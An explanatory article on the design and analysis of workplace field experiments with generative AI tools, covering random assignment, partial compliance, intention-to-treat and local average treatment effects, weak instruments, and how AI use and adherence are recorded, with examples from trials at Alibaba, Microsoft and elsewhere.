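# Field experiments on generative AI at work: adherence, partial compliance and the measurement of treatment

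## What does a workplace AI experiment randomise, and what is left to the worker?

In a field experiment on generative AI at work, a firm gives a random selection of its workers a tool that writes text or code on request, and compares their results with those of colleagues who go without. Firms have run such trials in customer service, programming, office work and medical note-taking. Random selection makes the comparison fair because only chance separates the two groups before the tool arrives. But workers can usually leave the tool closed, or open it and disregard what it produces, and researchers have to decide how to handle that before they can say what effect the tool had.

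*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, began in January 2024 among staff who deal with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat on Taobao, its shopping platform. During the chat, treated agents saw an extra message box in which an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen language models proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step, for instance that the customer was asking about an exchange and that the agent could speed it up. Only the agent saw this suggestion, and could send it with one click, copy it into the chat and rewrite it, or ignore it and type something else.

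Alibaba used agent ID numbers to draw 2,895 agents into the treatment group and 3,045 into the control group. This draw, the *assignment*, determined *access*, meaning whether an agent could use the assistant, because the software showed the assistant only to treated agents. *Use* was up to the agents. Ni and colleagues count a chat as one with use if the agent sent an AI suggestion in it, edited or not, and on an average day a treated agent did so in 28.7% of chats. *Adherence* is what the agent did with the suggestion. It is complete if the agent sent the suggestion unchanged (21.9% of chats), partial if the agent edited it first (7.0%), and absent otherwise. The last step is the *outcome*, such as the length of the chat or the customer's rating.

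Alibaba controlled assignment and access, and the agents controlled use and adherence. Over the four weeks, 17.9% of treated agents never sent a suggestion, while 6.2% sent one in every chat. *Take-up*, the share of workers offered a tool who use it at all, was therefore about 82%. This figure depends on what the log can register, because an agent who read the diagnosis, agreed with it and typed the reply by hand was recorded as a non-user.

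Agents in the lowest fifth by earlier customer ratings used the assistant in 39.3% of chats, compared with 18.3% for those in the top fifth. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore largely mean comparing weaker agents with stronger ones, and the tool would look harmful even if it had no effect. Comparing chats with and without use would bias the result in the tool's favour. Agents sent suggestions somewhat more often when the AI's diagnosis matched the category they themselves recorded at the end, so the chats with use contain a disproportionate share of good suggestions. Only a comparison of the groups as randomly assigned avoids both biases.

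### Potential outcomes and noncompliance

Each worker has two potential outcomes: Y(1), her result if she is randomly assigned to the treatment group, and Y(0), her result if she is assigned to the control group. The effect of assignment on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she is assigned to only one group. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average of this effect across workers, called the intention-to-treat (ITT) effect. The mean result in the treatment group estimates the mean of Y(1) for everyone in the trial, the mean result in the control group estimates the mean of Y(0), and the difference between the two estimates the ITT effect.

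Use has potential values too. D(1) is 1 if a worker would use the tool when assigned to it and 0 if she would not, and D(0) is defined in the same way for assignment to the control group. A *complier* has D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0, so she uses the tool only if assigned to it. A *never-taker* has 0 for both and an *always-taker* has 1 for both. Researchers generally assume that nobody would use the tool only when the firm withholds it, and at Alibaba this assumption was safe because control agents had no box to click. The local average treatment effect (LATE) is the average effect of use among compliers.

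The labels describe what a worker would do both with and without access, but the records show only one of the two. At Alibaba, never-takers can be identified in the treatment group but not in the control group, because the records can't show whether an agent without the assistant would have used it. The labels also fit best when use is measured as yes or no. Ni and colleagues measure it as a share of chats and define a complier as any agent whose use rose because of access.

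*Compliance* means behaving as assigned. A worker who doesn't comply can still be doing the job well, for example by ignoring a poor suggestion. The analysis depends on whether noncompliance occurs in one group or in both. In the Alibaba experiment it was one-sided, because treated agents could decline the assistant but control agents could not obtain it.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Word, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Noncompliance was two-sided, since a tenth of the workers with licences never used them and some workers in the control group got licences anyway. Random assignment controlled access less reliably in this trial because Microsoft depended on its customers to follow the assignment for six months.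 Two more firms signed up but did not carry out the randomisation, so the researchers dropped them. These compliance problems concern only Copilot, and workers in either group may also have been using ChatGPT, which had been public for most of a year when the trial began.

### What the firm draws lots for

Both trials randomised access for individuals. So did the three trials of a coding assistant, covering 4,867 software developers, that *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses together. Firms find this design easy to accept when the tool is scarce. Each company in the Microsoft trial could buy at most 300 Copilot licences, so most employees would have gone without one anyway, and a lottery was a reasonable way to allocate some of the licences. However, people given access may not use the tool much. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation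 Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial at UCLA that gave physicians one of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The physicians used them in only 30–34% of visits, and about 15% of those with a scribe never used it.

If everybody already has the tool, a firm can use an *encouragement design*, which randomises an invitation, a reminder or a training course instead of access. Noncompliance is almost certain to be two-sided, because some people ignore the invitation and others use the tool without one. The effect of use can then be estimated only from workers who change their use of the tool because of the invitation, and if there are few of them, the experiment provides little information about that effect.

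The Microsoft trial shows where such a draw would be useful. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than did the industry or the worker's earlier habits in Outlook, Teams and Word. Training might explain the gap, but the firms chose whether to offer any, so Dillon and colleagues could not tell. The literature does not always distinguish encouragement from access. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), for example, describes treated workers in AI trials as "encouraged to use GenAI" and control workers as having no access.

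Randomising individuals also tends to leave few people on each team with the tool. For the median worker in the Microsoft trial, 11.9% of close coworkers had Copilot. Time spent on email fell but time in meetings did not. One explanation Dillon and colleagues favour is that workers can change their own email habits but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. They could not test this properly because, even among workers with an above-median share of equipped colleagues, the average share was 37%.

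Assigning whole teams would give everyone in a meeting the same treatment status. It would also contain *spillovers*, the effects of one worker's treatment on another worker's outcome, as long as they stay within the team. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the ways participants affect one another. The drawback is lower statistical power, because a team counts more or less as one observation. A firm with 1,000 employees in teams of ten has only 100 units to randomise.

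A firm that plans to give the tool to everyone can randomise the start date. For example, some branches or workers might start in March and others in June, with the late starters serving as the control group until then. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so it may miss effects that take longer to appear. Alibaba's four-week trial had the same limit, since the company gave the assistant to all agents the day after the trial ended.

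A staggered rollout is an experiment only if the firm randomises the order in which workers get the tool, and some of the best-known evidence comes from rollouts where the firm did not. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, a minority of whom received a GPT-based assistant at different times in 2020 and 2021. Their estimate of the average productivity gain, about 15% by Lobentanzer's account, comes mainly from comparing how productivity changed when agents got the tool with how it changed among agents who got it later or not at all during the study. This method is respectable, but it assumes that productivity would otherwise have changed in the same way for both groups, an assumption that randomising access would have made unnecessary.

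The same question applies to *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of a firm that required each employee to make 200 AI queries a month, fined those who fell short, and later lowered the target branch by branch. The reliability of the estimated effect of the lower target depends on how the firm chose which branches went first. Even under a quota, workers kept some choice over how they used AI. Many met the target by gaming the count, so the firm could not assume that the recorded queries were useful.

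The smallest unit commonly randomised is the single task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took 246 real programming tasks from 16 experienced developers and randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Each developer's tasks with AI can be compared with their tasks without it, which makes an estimate possible with so few people. The design requires tasks that don't affect each other, so it would have suited Alibaba's chats poorly. Agents there had two or three chats open at once, and among the top fifth of agents, using the assistant lengthened the time they spent away from a given customer while they attended to others. If Alibaba had randomised chats, the treated ones would have affected the untreated ones.

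Some experiments inside firms avoid the problem of partial compliance by workers because the result does not depend on a worker choosing to use the tool. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven applications at an online retailer, one of which added AI-generated text to product descriptions. In six of the seven experiments, the company randomised customers, up to 13 million in a single trial, and the AI ran mostly in the background. Being assigned to the AI was therefore nearly the same as being treated. But such trials cannot show what employees do with suggestions they are free to refuse.

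### Set tasks under instruction

Researchers can also ensure that people use the tool by taking them out of their ordinary work for an hour or a day. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on one-day online workshops held at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, between May and July 2024. Research and commercial staff developed new ideas for their own business units. The experiment randomised whether each person worked alone or in a pair, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July session). The analysis covers 791 people and 550 solutions, since each pair submitted one. Graders who did not know the conditions scored the work of individuals with AI 0.37 standard deviations above that of individuals without it, and the work of pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations above the same baseline.

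The organisers controlled much more than Alibaba or Microsoft had. Everyone in the AI conditions had an hour's training in how to prompt the chatbot and a sheet of recommended prompts, and the researchers recorded every exchange. Participants still decided how to use the chatbot. Only 38% used the recommended prompts, and those who did not use them performed just as well. Many took more than three-quarters of their final text almost word for word from the AI, while others kept none of its text and seem to have used the chatbot to think with. Of the people who worked alone without AI, 81% had access to ChatGPT in their normal jobs, so "without AI" describes only their day at the workshop.

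In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of students, two proctors in each computer room noted on a seating chart anyone in the AI-forbidden group who opened a chatbot, and an exit survey also asked about chatbot use. The script for the other group only permitted AI, calling it "completely allowed", so students there could still decline to use it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) recruited participants from online survey panels and gave the treated group a tutorial on the assistant before the task, in a session of about 20 minutes.

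These designs leave out the decision that matters most in an office, whether to open the tool at all and for which part of the job. *The Cybernetic Teammate* is a field experiment in its authors' view because it used real business problems and real employees, but they concede that a single day online omits the long coordination and rework of normal projects. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, an earlier write-up of the Microsoft trial, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) object that laboratory studies instruct people to use AI on a task chosen to suit it. Their own data give this objection some support. Copilot users at the 66 firms finished documents only slightly faster on average. The difference could be due to chance, and it was far smaller than the gain in a well-known laboratory study of writing with ChatGPT.

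### What counts as the treatment

*Principles and Guidelines* defines an AI trial as one that measures the causal effect of "AI access or use" on an outcome, but the effects of access and use are different quantities. In the Microsoft trial, access to Copilot cut the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. Regular use, which Dillon and colleagues define as use in at least half the weeks, cut it by 3.6 hours. If they had counted anyone who opened Copilot even once as a user, the estimated effect of use would have been close to that of access, because more than 90% of the treated workers would have qualified.

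The phrase "the effect of the AI tool" has no definite meaning until researchers specify what the treated workers received or did, and what the others had instead. The guidelines provide a template sentence for researchers to complete with the population, the access condition, the alternative and the period. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for a department needs the 1.3-hour estimate, because some staff won't use the tool. The 3.6-hour estimate is more useful to a worker considering using Copilot regularly, provided she resembles the people who became regular users because they were given a licence.

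## Which effects can be estimated when only some workers use the tool?

The 3.6-hour Copilot estimate is essentially the 1.3-hour estimate divided by the share of workers who became regular users because they received a licence, roughly 36% (1.3/3.6). This calculation relies on four assumptions, and a lottery alone guarantees only one of them.

### From the ITT effect to the LATE

Suppose a firm randomly divides its workers into two equal groups and gives one group an AI tool that the other cannot get. In the treatment group, 40% of workers use the tool, which raises their weekly output from 100 units to 110. The other 60% never use it and produce 90. Because the firm assigned workers at random, about 40% of the control group would have used the tool if they had been given it, and these workers produce 100 units. The other 60% would not have used it and produce 90.

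Average output is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 90 = 98 in the treatment group and 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 90 = 94 in the control group. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the difference, 4 units. A researcher can calculate it from output records and the assignment list without knowing who used the tool.

For the LATE she also needs the usage log, which shows that the 60% who left the tool closed produced 90 on average. The control group must contain about as many such people, producing about as much, so the other 40% of the control group must have averaged (94 − 0.6 × 90) / 0.4 = 100. She can't tell which control workers these are, but their average is the right benchmark for the users' 110, so the LATE is 10. She can also calculate it more directly. If the tool changed nothing for the people who didn't use it, the whole difference of 4 between the two groups comes from 40% of the treatment group, and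 the LATE is 4 / 0.4 = 10.

The shortcut also works when some control workers get hold of the tool. Never-takers and always-takers behave the same way whichever group they land in, so assignment has no effect on their output, and

ITT effect = (share of compliers) × (average gain from use among compliers).

Users in the treatment group are the compliers plus the always-takers, while users in the control group are the always-takers alone. Subtracting one share from the other leaves the share of compliers. This difference in use is the *first stage*, and dividing by it gives

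LATE = ITT effect / first stage = (Y_T − Y_C) / (D_T − D_C),

where Y_T and Y_C are average output in the treatment and control groups, and D_T and D_C are the shares of each group that use the tool. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, has a case with noncompliance on both sides. A tenth of the treatment group refuses the treatment and a tenth of the control group obtains it, which leaves 80% compliers. The ITT effect is 40, so the LATE is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

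In *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved that the ratio equals the average effect among people whose participation the assignment changes. In *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1996) expressed the result in terms of compliance types. Economists call random assignment used this way an *instrument*.

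### Why comparing users with non-users goes wrong

Two simpler comparisons can mislead. A *per-protocol* comparison keeps only the people who behaved as assigned, so here it compares users in the treatment group with the whole control group. An *as-treated* comparison ignores assignment and compares everyone in either group who used the tool with everyone who didn't. The table gives the results for the example and for the same firm with the baselines swapped, so that users would have produced 90 without the tool and non-users 100.

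| Comparison | Users would have produced 100, non-users 90 | Users would have produced 90, non-users 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ITT: treatment group minus control group | 98 − 94 = 4 | 100 − 96 = 4 |
| LATE: ITT divided by 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Per-protocol: treated users minus control group | 110 − 94 = 16 | 100 − 96 = 4 |
| As-treated: all users minus all non-users | 110 − 92.5 = 17.5 | 100 − 97.5 = 2.5 |

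The tool adds 10 units to a user's output in both columns. The per-protocol comparison misses this because 60% of the control group would not have used the tool even with access. If these people produce 10 units less than the users would without the tool, the benchmark is 6 units too low and the estimate rises to 16. If they produce 10 units more, the estimate falls to 4. The as-treated comparison is off by 7.5 units instead of 6, because it also puts the treatment group's non-users in the benchmark, which raises the share of such people to 75%.

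Either comparison can overstate or understate the tool's effect, depending on whether the workers who choose to use it are stronger or weaker than those who don't. At Alibaba, agents with low earlier ratings used the assistant most, so the right-hand column is the better guide. If the gap between users and non-users is wide enough, the estimates can be negative even when the tool helps everyone who uses it. For example, if users would have produced 80 without the tool and non-users 100, the per-protocol estimate is −2 and the as-treated estimate is −5.

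Medical statisticians have warned for decades against excluding participants who don't receive their assigned treatment. *Understanding the Intention-to-treat Principle in Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a hypothetical trial of an operation that has no effect. Of 100 patients assigned to surgery, 15 die while waiting for it and 15 die afterwards, and 30 of the 100 control patients also die. A per-protocol analysis drops the 15 who died waiting and finds a death rate of 18% (15 of 85) against 30%, an apparent 41% reduction in risk. A firm would make the same mistake if it counted only the treatment-group workers who finished a three-week introduction to the tool. Workers who resigned or lost their jobs during those weeks would be excluded from the treatment group, while their counterparts would stay in the control group.

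Dropping people who deviate gives valid estimates if the deviations occur completely at random within each group, as Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) note in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*. That would be true if a server fault locked out a random fifth of the treated workers, but it is almost never true when workers themselves decide to ignore the tool. Statistical adjustment helps only to the extent that the firm has recorded the factors that affect both use and performance, and according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, such factors typically go unmeasured.

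*Methods in causal inference. Part 4* defines the *per-protocol effect* as the effect of the assigned treatment if everyone adhered perfectly. That effect is worth knowing, but the per-protocol comparison in the table does not estimate it, despite the similar name.

### Four assumptions and how an office can break them

*Independence* means that assignment is unrelated to how well workers would perform and to whether they would use the tool. A lottery ensures this unless someone interferes with it. Suppose a team leader gives one employee's unopened licence to an eager colleague, and the researchers then count whoever holds a licence as treated. The treatment group now includes people selected for enthusiasm, and even the ITT estimate is wrong. Analysing workers by the original list avoids the problem, but without a lottery researchers have no such list. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025)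 studies an AI tool for writing cover letters on a freelance platform. Workers with access were substantially more active than those without it, and the estimates depend on comparing how the two groups changed after the tool arrived.

*Relevance* means that assignment changes use. An invitation to a chatbot course does not meet this condition if nobody reads it, or if everybody was already using the chatbot and their use doesn't change. Researchers can check relevance directly by comparing use in the two groups, but they cannot confirm the other assumptions directly from the data.

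*Exclusion* means that assignment affects output only through the use that researchers measure. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls this the most critical and typically the most controversial assumption of the method, and it is open to doubt in AI trials. A licence may come with a training day that improves people's work whether or not they open the tool, or a manager may expect more from licence-holders and give them harder cases. With a suggestion box, workers can learn from advice they never send, and Ni and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiment.

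When non-users also benefit from access, dividing the ITT effect by the share of users overstates the effect of use, and the error grows as that share falls. Suppose that in the example firm, the 60% who never send a suggestion still gain 2 units from reading them. The ITT effect becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, which is correct as the effect of access, but dividing it by 0.4 gives a "LATE" of 13 for a tool whose use adds 10. If only 10% of workers were users, the ITT effect would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the ratio would be 28, because 1.8 of the 2.8 units come from gains to non-users.

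Imbens advises thinking about exclusion separately for each compliance type, which is especially useful in encouragement designs. The invitation is unlikely to affect a never-taker who skips the training course. But an always-taker who attends may become much better at a tool she was already using. Her output then rises while her recorded use stays at "yes", and her improvement is counted in the estimate as an effect on compliers.

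Data can sometimes reveal a violation. If the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an agent resolved a complaint the same day, the ITT effect cannot exceed the first stage. For example, if offering the tool raises the share of workers who use it by 8 percentage points, that extra use alone cannot raise the share of complaints resolved the same day by 12 points. Passing this check proves little because many violations are too small for it to detect.

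*Monotonicity* rules out *defiers*, people who would use the tool only when the firm withholds it. Defiers can exist when workers have access to substitutes. For example, employees who have been quietly using a chatbot on their phones might stop when the firm enrols them in a programme that logs every query. A training course that focuses on the tool's mistakes could also lead previously satisfied users to stop.

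Suppose 50% of workers are compliers who gain 10 units from using the tool, and 10% are defiers who gain 30 from it but lose that gain when assigned to the treatment group. The ITT effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 2, the first stage is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the ratio is 5, although every complier and defier gains at least 10 from use. If the defiers gained 50 instead, the ratio would be zero. Imbens and Angrist made the general point that, without monotonicity, a treatment that benefits everyone can appear to have no effect or to do harm. The distortion is minor if there are few defiers compared with compliers.

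They also give an example where monotonicity is hard to believe even though nobody is being perverse. Applicants for a social programme are randomly assigned to one of two officials for screening. The LATE is meaningful only if the more lenient official would accept every applicant whom the stricter one would accept, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. A similar problem could arise in a firm that randomly assigned employees to one of two managers for approval to use an AI tool, since one manager might favour fast typists and the other careful ones.

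Both estimates further assume that one worker's assignment leaves other workers' output alone, so spillovers undermine the ITT effect as well as the LATE.

### When assignment barely changes use

Dividing the ITT effect by the first stage also increases its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation in an estimate. Suppose the firm estimates an ITT effect of 4 with a standard error of 1. The LATE is then 10 with a standard error of about 2.5, which is still informative. If only 5% of the treatment group used the tool, the ITT effect would be 0.5, and with the same standard error of 1 the LATE would be 10 with a standard error of about 20. The data would then be compatible with either a large harm or a large benefit. When the ITT effect is indistinguishable from zero, dividing it by the first stage can't produce a convincing LATE.

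Imbens reanalyses a flu-vaccine trial in which the researchers could not assign vaccinations, so they sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients. Among 2,861 patients, 18.9% got the vaccine without a letter and 30.8% with one, so the letter changed the treatment of about 12% of them. Hospital visits for flu were 1.5 percentage points lower with the letter (standard error 1.1). The LATE, the estimated effect of vaccination on the patients whose treatment the letter changed, was a fall of 12.5 points (standard error 9.0). A firm that emails staff encouraging them to try an AI assistant should expect similarly imprecise estimates unless its emails are unusually persuasive.

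A first stage that is small relative to its standard error also creates a bias. The square of the ratio between the two is the *F-statistic*, and an instrument with a low F is called a *weak instrument*. Low use alone does not make an instrument weak. If 5% of 1,000 treated workers use a tool that 1,000 control workers cannot get, F is above 50, because a difference of 50 users to none is very unlikely to arise by chance. If 63% of 500 invited workers use a tool and 60% of 500 uninvited workers do, F is about 1. Weak instruments are therefore mostly a problem for encouragement designs and for trials in which many control workers use AI.

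With a weak instrument, the estimated LATE drifts towards the ordinary comparison of users with non-users, which brings back the selection problem that random assignment was meant to remove. In *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, Angrist and Kolesár (2021) argue that this bias rarely misleads anyone when there is a single instrument, because the confidence intervals widen as the bias grows. They calculate that a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time gives them less than 10% of the time, however weak the instrument, as long as the correlation between the hidden causes of use and those of the outcome stays below 0.76. In three well-known economic studies, they estimate this correlation at no more than 0.47. Other econometricians prefer to guard against the worst case, a correlation of 1. Angrist and Kolesár's view seems reasonable for workplace AI, since a correlation near 0.8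 would require that whatever makes people open the tool be almost the same thing that makes them productive.

Researchers commonly check F first and abandon the analysis if it is below 10, and there is more agreement that this is a mistake. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) traces the threshold to work on a different question, the bias of estimates relative to an ordinary regression, and notes that the standard tables give 16.38 for tests with one instrument. More importantly, screening on any such threshold makes the errors worse, because the studies that pass include those in which luck inflated the first stage. Angrist and Kolesár find that screening on whether the first stage has the expected sign, however, is harmless and roughly halves the typical bias.

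An older method, the Anderson–Rubin procedure, avoids dividing. It subtracts a candidate effect, say 10 units, from the output of everyone who used the tool, then checks whether the treatment and control groups still differ. The confidence interval consists of all candidate values for which they don't. *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (Li, 2025) compares this procedure with the tF method, a recent alternative that adjusts the usual interval according to F. Using data from studies in the *American Economic Review*, Li found that Anderson–Rubin typically gave shorter intervals and detected more effects, although tF has a theoretical advantage in expected length.

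### Licences, fees and mandates

*Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* describes the ITT effect as the average impact of the offer of an intervention. A firm makes such an offer when it buys a licence for every employee. In the worked example, the firm loses money if each licence costs as much as 5 units of output, because the average licence-holder produces only 4 units more. If the vendor instead charges the same 5 units only for each person who uses the tool, the firm comes out ahead, because each user produces 10 more.

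In the UCLA trial of two AI scribes, Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, Lobentanzer reports. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. A hospital that pays for every physician needs the 9.5% figure for its budget, while one that pays per visit needs the saving in visits where the physician used the scribe. Multiplying by three gives a saving of very roughly 29% in those visits, assuming that the scribe did not affect the others. The 95% confidence interval also triples, from 1.8–17.2% to about 5–52%.

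Neither estimate gives the effect of making the tool compulsory. Any further change in output would come from the never-takers, whom the trial never observed using the tool. If the tool would also add 10 units to each never-taker's output, a mandate would raise the average gain in the example from 4 to 10. If it would have no effect on them, the average would stay at 4. If it would lower their output by 5 units each, the average would fall to 1.

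There is reason to expect the tool's effect on never-takers to differ from its effect on compliers. Imbens recalls an old economic model in which people choose between hunting and fishing according to which they do better. If workers choose tools the same way, they will decline one that offers them little, and the LATE will overstate what a mandate would achieve. But people also ignore software out of distrust, habit or lack of time to learn it, and they could gain as much as anyone. The reliable way to learn a mandate's effect is to randomise the mandate itself, because going from a LATE to an average for the whole population is "inherently speculative", as Angrist writes in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*.

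Failing that, researchers can calculate bounds. If the firm in the example is confident that its never-takers would average between 70 and 120 units with the tool, the effect on them lies between −20 and 30, and the average effect on all workers lies between −8 and 22. In the flu trial, where the only restriction was that a patient either went to hospital or didn't, the bounds on the vaccine's average effect ranged from a fall of 24 percentage points in hospital visits to a rise of 64. Imbens recommends reporting bounds alongside the LATE, since bounds alone can hide good evidence of a benefit to compliers.

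Who the compliers are also depends on how the experiment encourages use. A free licence leads anyone mildly curious to use the tool, while a reminder email affects only people who already have it but keep forgetting to use it. Two sound trials of the same assistant can therefore produce different LATEs without contradicting each other.

### Which estimate should be the headline?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends making the ITT analysis primary and using the complier effect (LATE) as a sensitivity check. The case for this order is that the ITT effect needs fewer assumptions. Random assignment justifies it directly, as the statistician David Freedman argued, whereas the LATE also depends on exclusion and monotonicity, which researchers have to defend with knowledge of the workplace.

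Some critics doubt that the LATE is worth knowing. The economist Angus Deaton wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". The computer scientist Judea Pearl asked whether researchers who focus on compliers are really interested in them or just find them mathematically convenient. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that nobody can say precisely who the compliers are, which may limit the estimate's value for policy.

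Imbens defended estimating the average effect for compliers in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009) and again in the 2014 review. In the review, he argues that noncompliance has made the ideal experiment impossible, and that compliers are the only group whose average effect the data can identify. He compares the situation to a drug trial that enrolled only men. He says researchers should report the result for men and admit that it may not hold for women, rather than discard it. He concedes that the problem is worse with compliers, because researchers can tell who is a man but not who is a complier.

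In many AI trials, that concession is greater than necessary. When the control group has no access to the tool, there are no always-takers, so everyone in the treatment group who uses it is a complier and can be identified from the usage log. The LATE is then the average effect on the people who used the tool, which is easy to understand. Deaton's complaint applies more strongly to encouragement designs, where the compliers are mixed in with people who would have used the tool anyway.

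Supporters of the LATE can also say that the ITT effect generalises poorly to other firms. It combines the tool's effect with how many people happened to use it during the trial, so a firm with better training or more sceptical staff will get a different estimate from the same software. *Signaling in the Age of AI* reports both estimates for this kind of reason. Some workers with access to the cover-letter tool never used it, and the rest used it for only some of their applications. The study calls its ITT estimate a lower bound on the effect of use. That is right for the people who chose to use the tool, if it is beneficial, but not for the workforce as a whole. If the tool would harm the never-takers, the average effect of making everyone use it can be lower than the ITT effect, as in the mandate that yields 1 unit instead of 4.

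On balance, the guidelines have the order right for a firm deciding whether to buy, provided that researchers report the first stage next to the ITT effect so that readers can calculate the LATE themselves. Errors in measuring use also distort the LATE. If the log in the worked example missed half of the users, the ITT effect would still be 4, but the first stage would appear as 20% and the estimated effect of use would double to 20.

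## How is it recorded whether a worker used the AI or followed its advice?

A usage log can miss people who benefited from a tool without visibly using it and include others who used it but didn't benefit. Which error is more common depends on the event the software records.

### What each kind of record misses

The easiest record to obtain is the list of activated licences. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) count each customer-support agent as treated from the day her account on the AI system was created. That date is right for estimating the effect of access, but it doesn't show whether the agent ever read a suggestion. The number of licences also understates the number of people who ever had one, because the company reassigned an agent's licence when she left.

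A log-in shows that a worker opened the software, but not that the AI offered her any suggestions. When this assistant crashed, agents who had already signed in could still receive suggestions, while those who signed in afterwards got none. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats.

Queries, the questions and instructions that workers type, are better evidence that somebody wanted help, but they usually don't show what happened to the answer. *When Less Is More* had the text and time of every query that employees of a medical-device company sent to its assistant, but could not determine whether anyone used the responses.

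Some tools offer advice unasked and log the suggestions they show, but workers may not read them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that raises alerts about clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Early in the rollout, an infant died after a visit during which the tool produced several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet track acknowledgements or display red alerts reliably.

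A click on "accept" or "send" is more precise, but it doesn't show what the worker did afterward. A programmer can accept a block of code and delete it a minute later, and the acceptance stays in the log. The opposite error occurred in the Alibaba trial, where an agent who retyped a suggestion counted as a non-user.

Comparing the suggested text with the final text counts a reply that the worker retyped and excludes suggested code that the worker later deleted. But it can also count text that matches by coincidence. One suggestion in the customer-support study was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which many agents would have written anyway. The comparison also misses a suggestion that an agent rejected but that gave her a better idea.

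If the tool points out an error, researchers can check whether the finished work still contains it. They also need to know how often workers would have corrected the error without being told.

Self-reports can cover what software cannot record, such as whether a worker read the advice or used a chatbot on a private phone, but they depend on memory, candour and who replies. At Penda, 63% of clinicians with the tool and 47% of those without it answered an anonymous survey. Every respondent with the tool said it improved care. Clinicians could also give each of the tool's responses a thumbs up or down. They rated only an eighth of the responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive.

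None of these records fully captures what workers learn from the AI. If a worker follows a suggestion on Monday and uses it again from memory on Thursday, the records show AI use only on Monday.

### Adherence as a share of what?

Suppose a support agent handles 100 chats in a five-day week. The AI assistant makes 195 suggestions, spread over 65 of the chats. She follows 39 of the suggestions, each in a different chat, and at least one every day.

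| Denominator | Calculation | Adherence or use |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 39 of 195 | 20% |
| All chats | 39 of 100 | 39% |
| Chats with a suggestion | 39 of 65 | 60% |
| Working days | 5 of 5 | 100% |

If she had instead followed three suggestions in each of 13 chats, the rate per suggestion would still be 20%, but the rate over all chats would fall to 13%. If the rate is calculated over workers, she counts as a user in both cases, and so does a colleague who followed only one suggestion all week.

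The 38% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report is a share of suggestions, while Alibaba's 28.7% is a share of chats, so the two are not comparable. A rate per suggestion also depends on how many suggestions the tool produces. If an update doubled the number shown and agents followed as many as before, the rate would halve even though they were getting the same help.

Average adherence also depends on how workers are weighted. If one agent follows 10 of 100 suggestions and another follows 9 of 10, the average of their two rates is 50%, but together they followed 17% of all suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weight each agent's monthly rate by the logarithm of the number of suggestions the agent received, which gives 37% in this example. They report average adherence as 38% in one passage and 35% in another, and a change in weighting could easily produce a gap of that size.

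### Copied or closely similar text: the customer-support study

The company in *Generative AI at Work* sells business software to small firms in the United States. Its support agents, who mostly work from offices in the Philippines, answer customers' technical questions by chat. Chats last about 40 minutes on average. The AI assistant was a GPT model that its developer trained further on past conversations, with special attention to those of top performers. It suggested replies and links to internal documentation, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

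The rollout took place mainly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Agents got access only after a three-hour online training session. Two employees of the AI developer ran all the sessions alongside their other work, and the company had budgeted for a limited number of licences, so most agents had to wait or went without. Office managers decided who attended and when. They tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not face long waits. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

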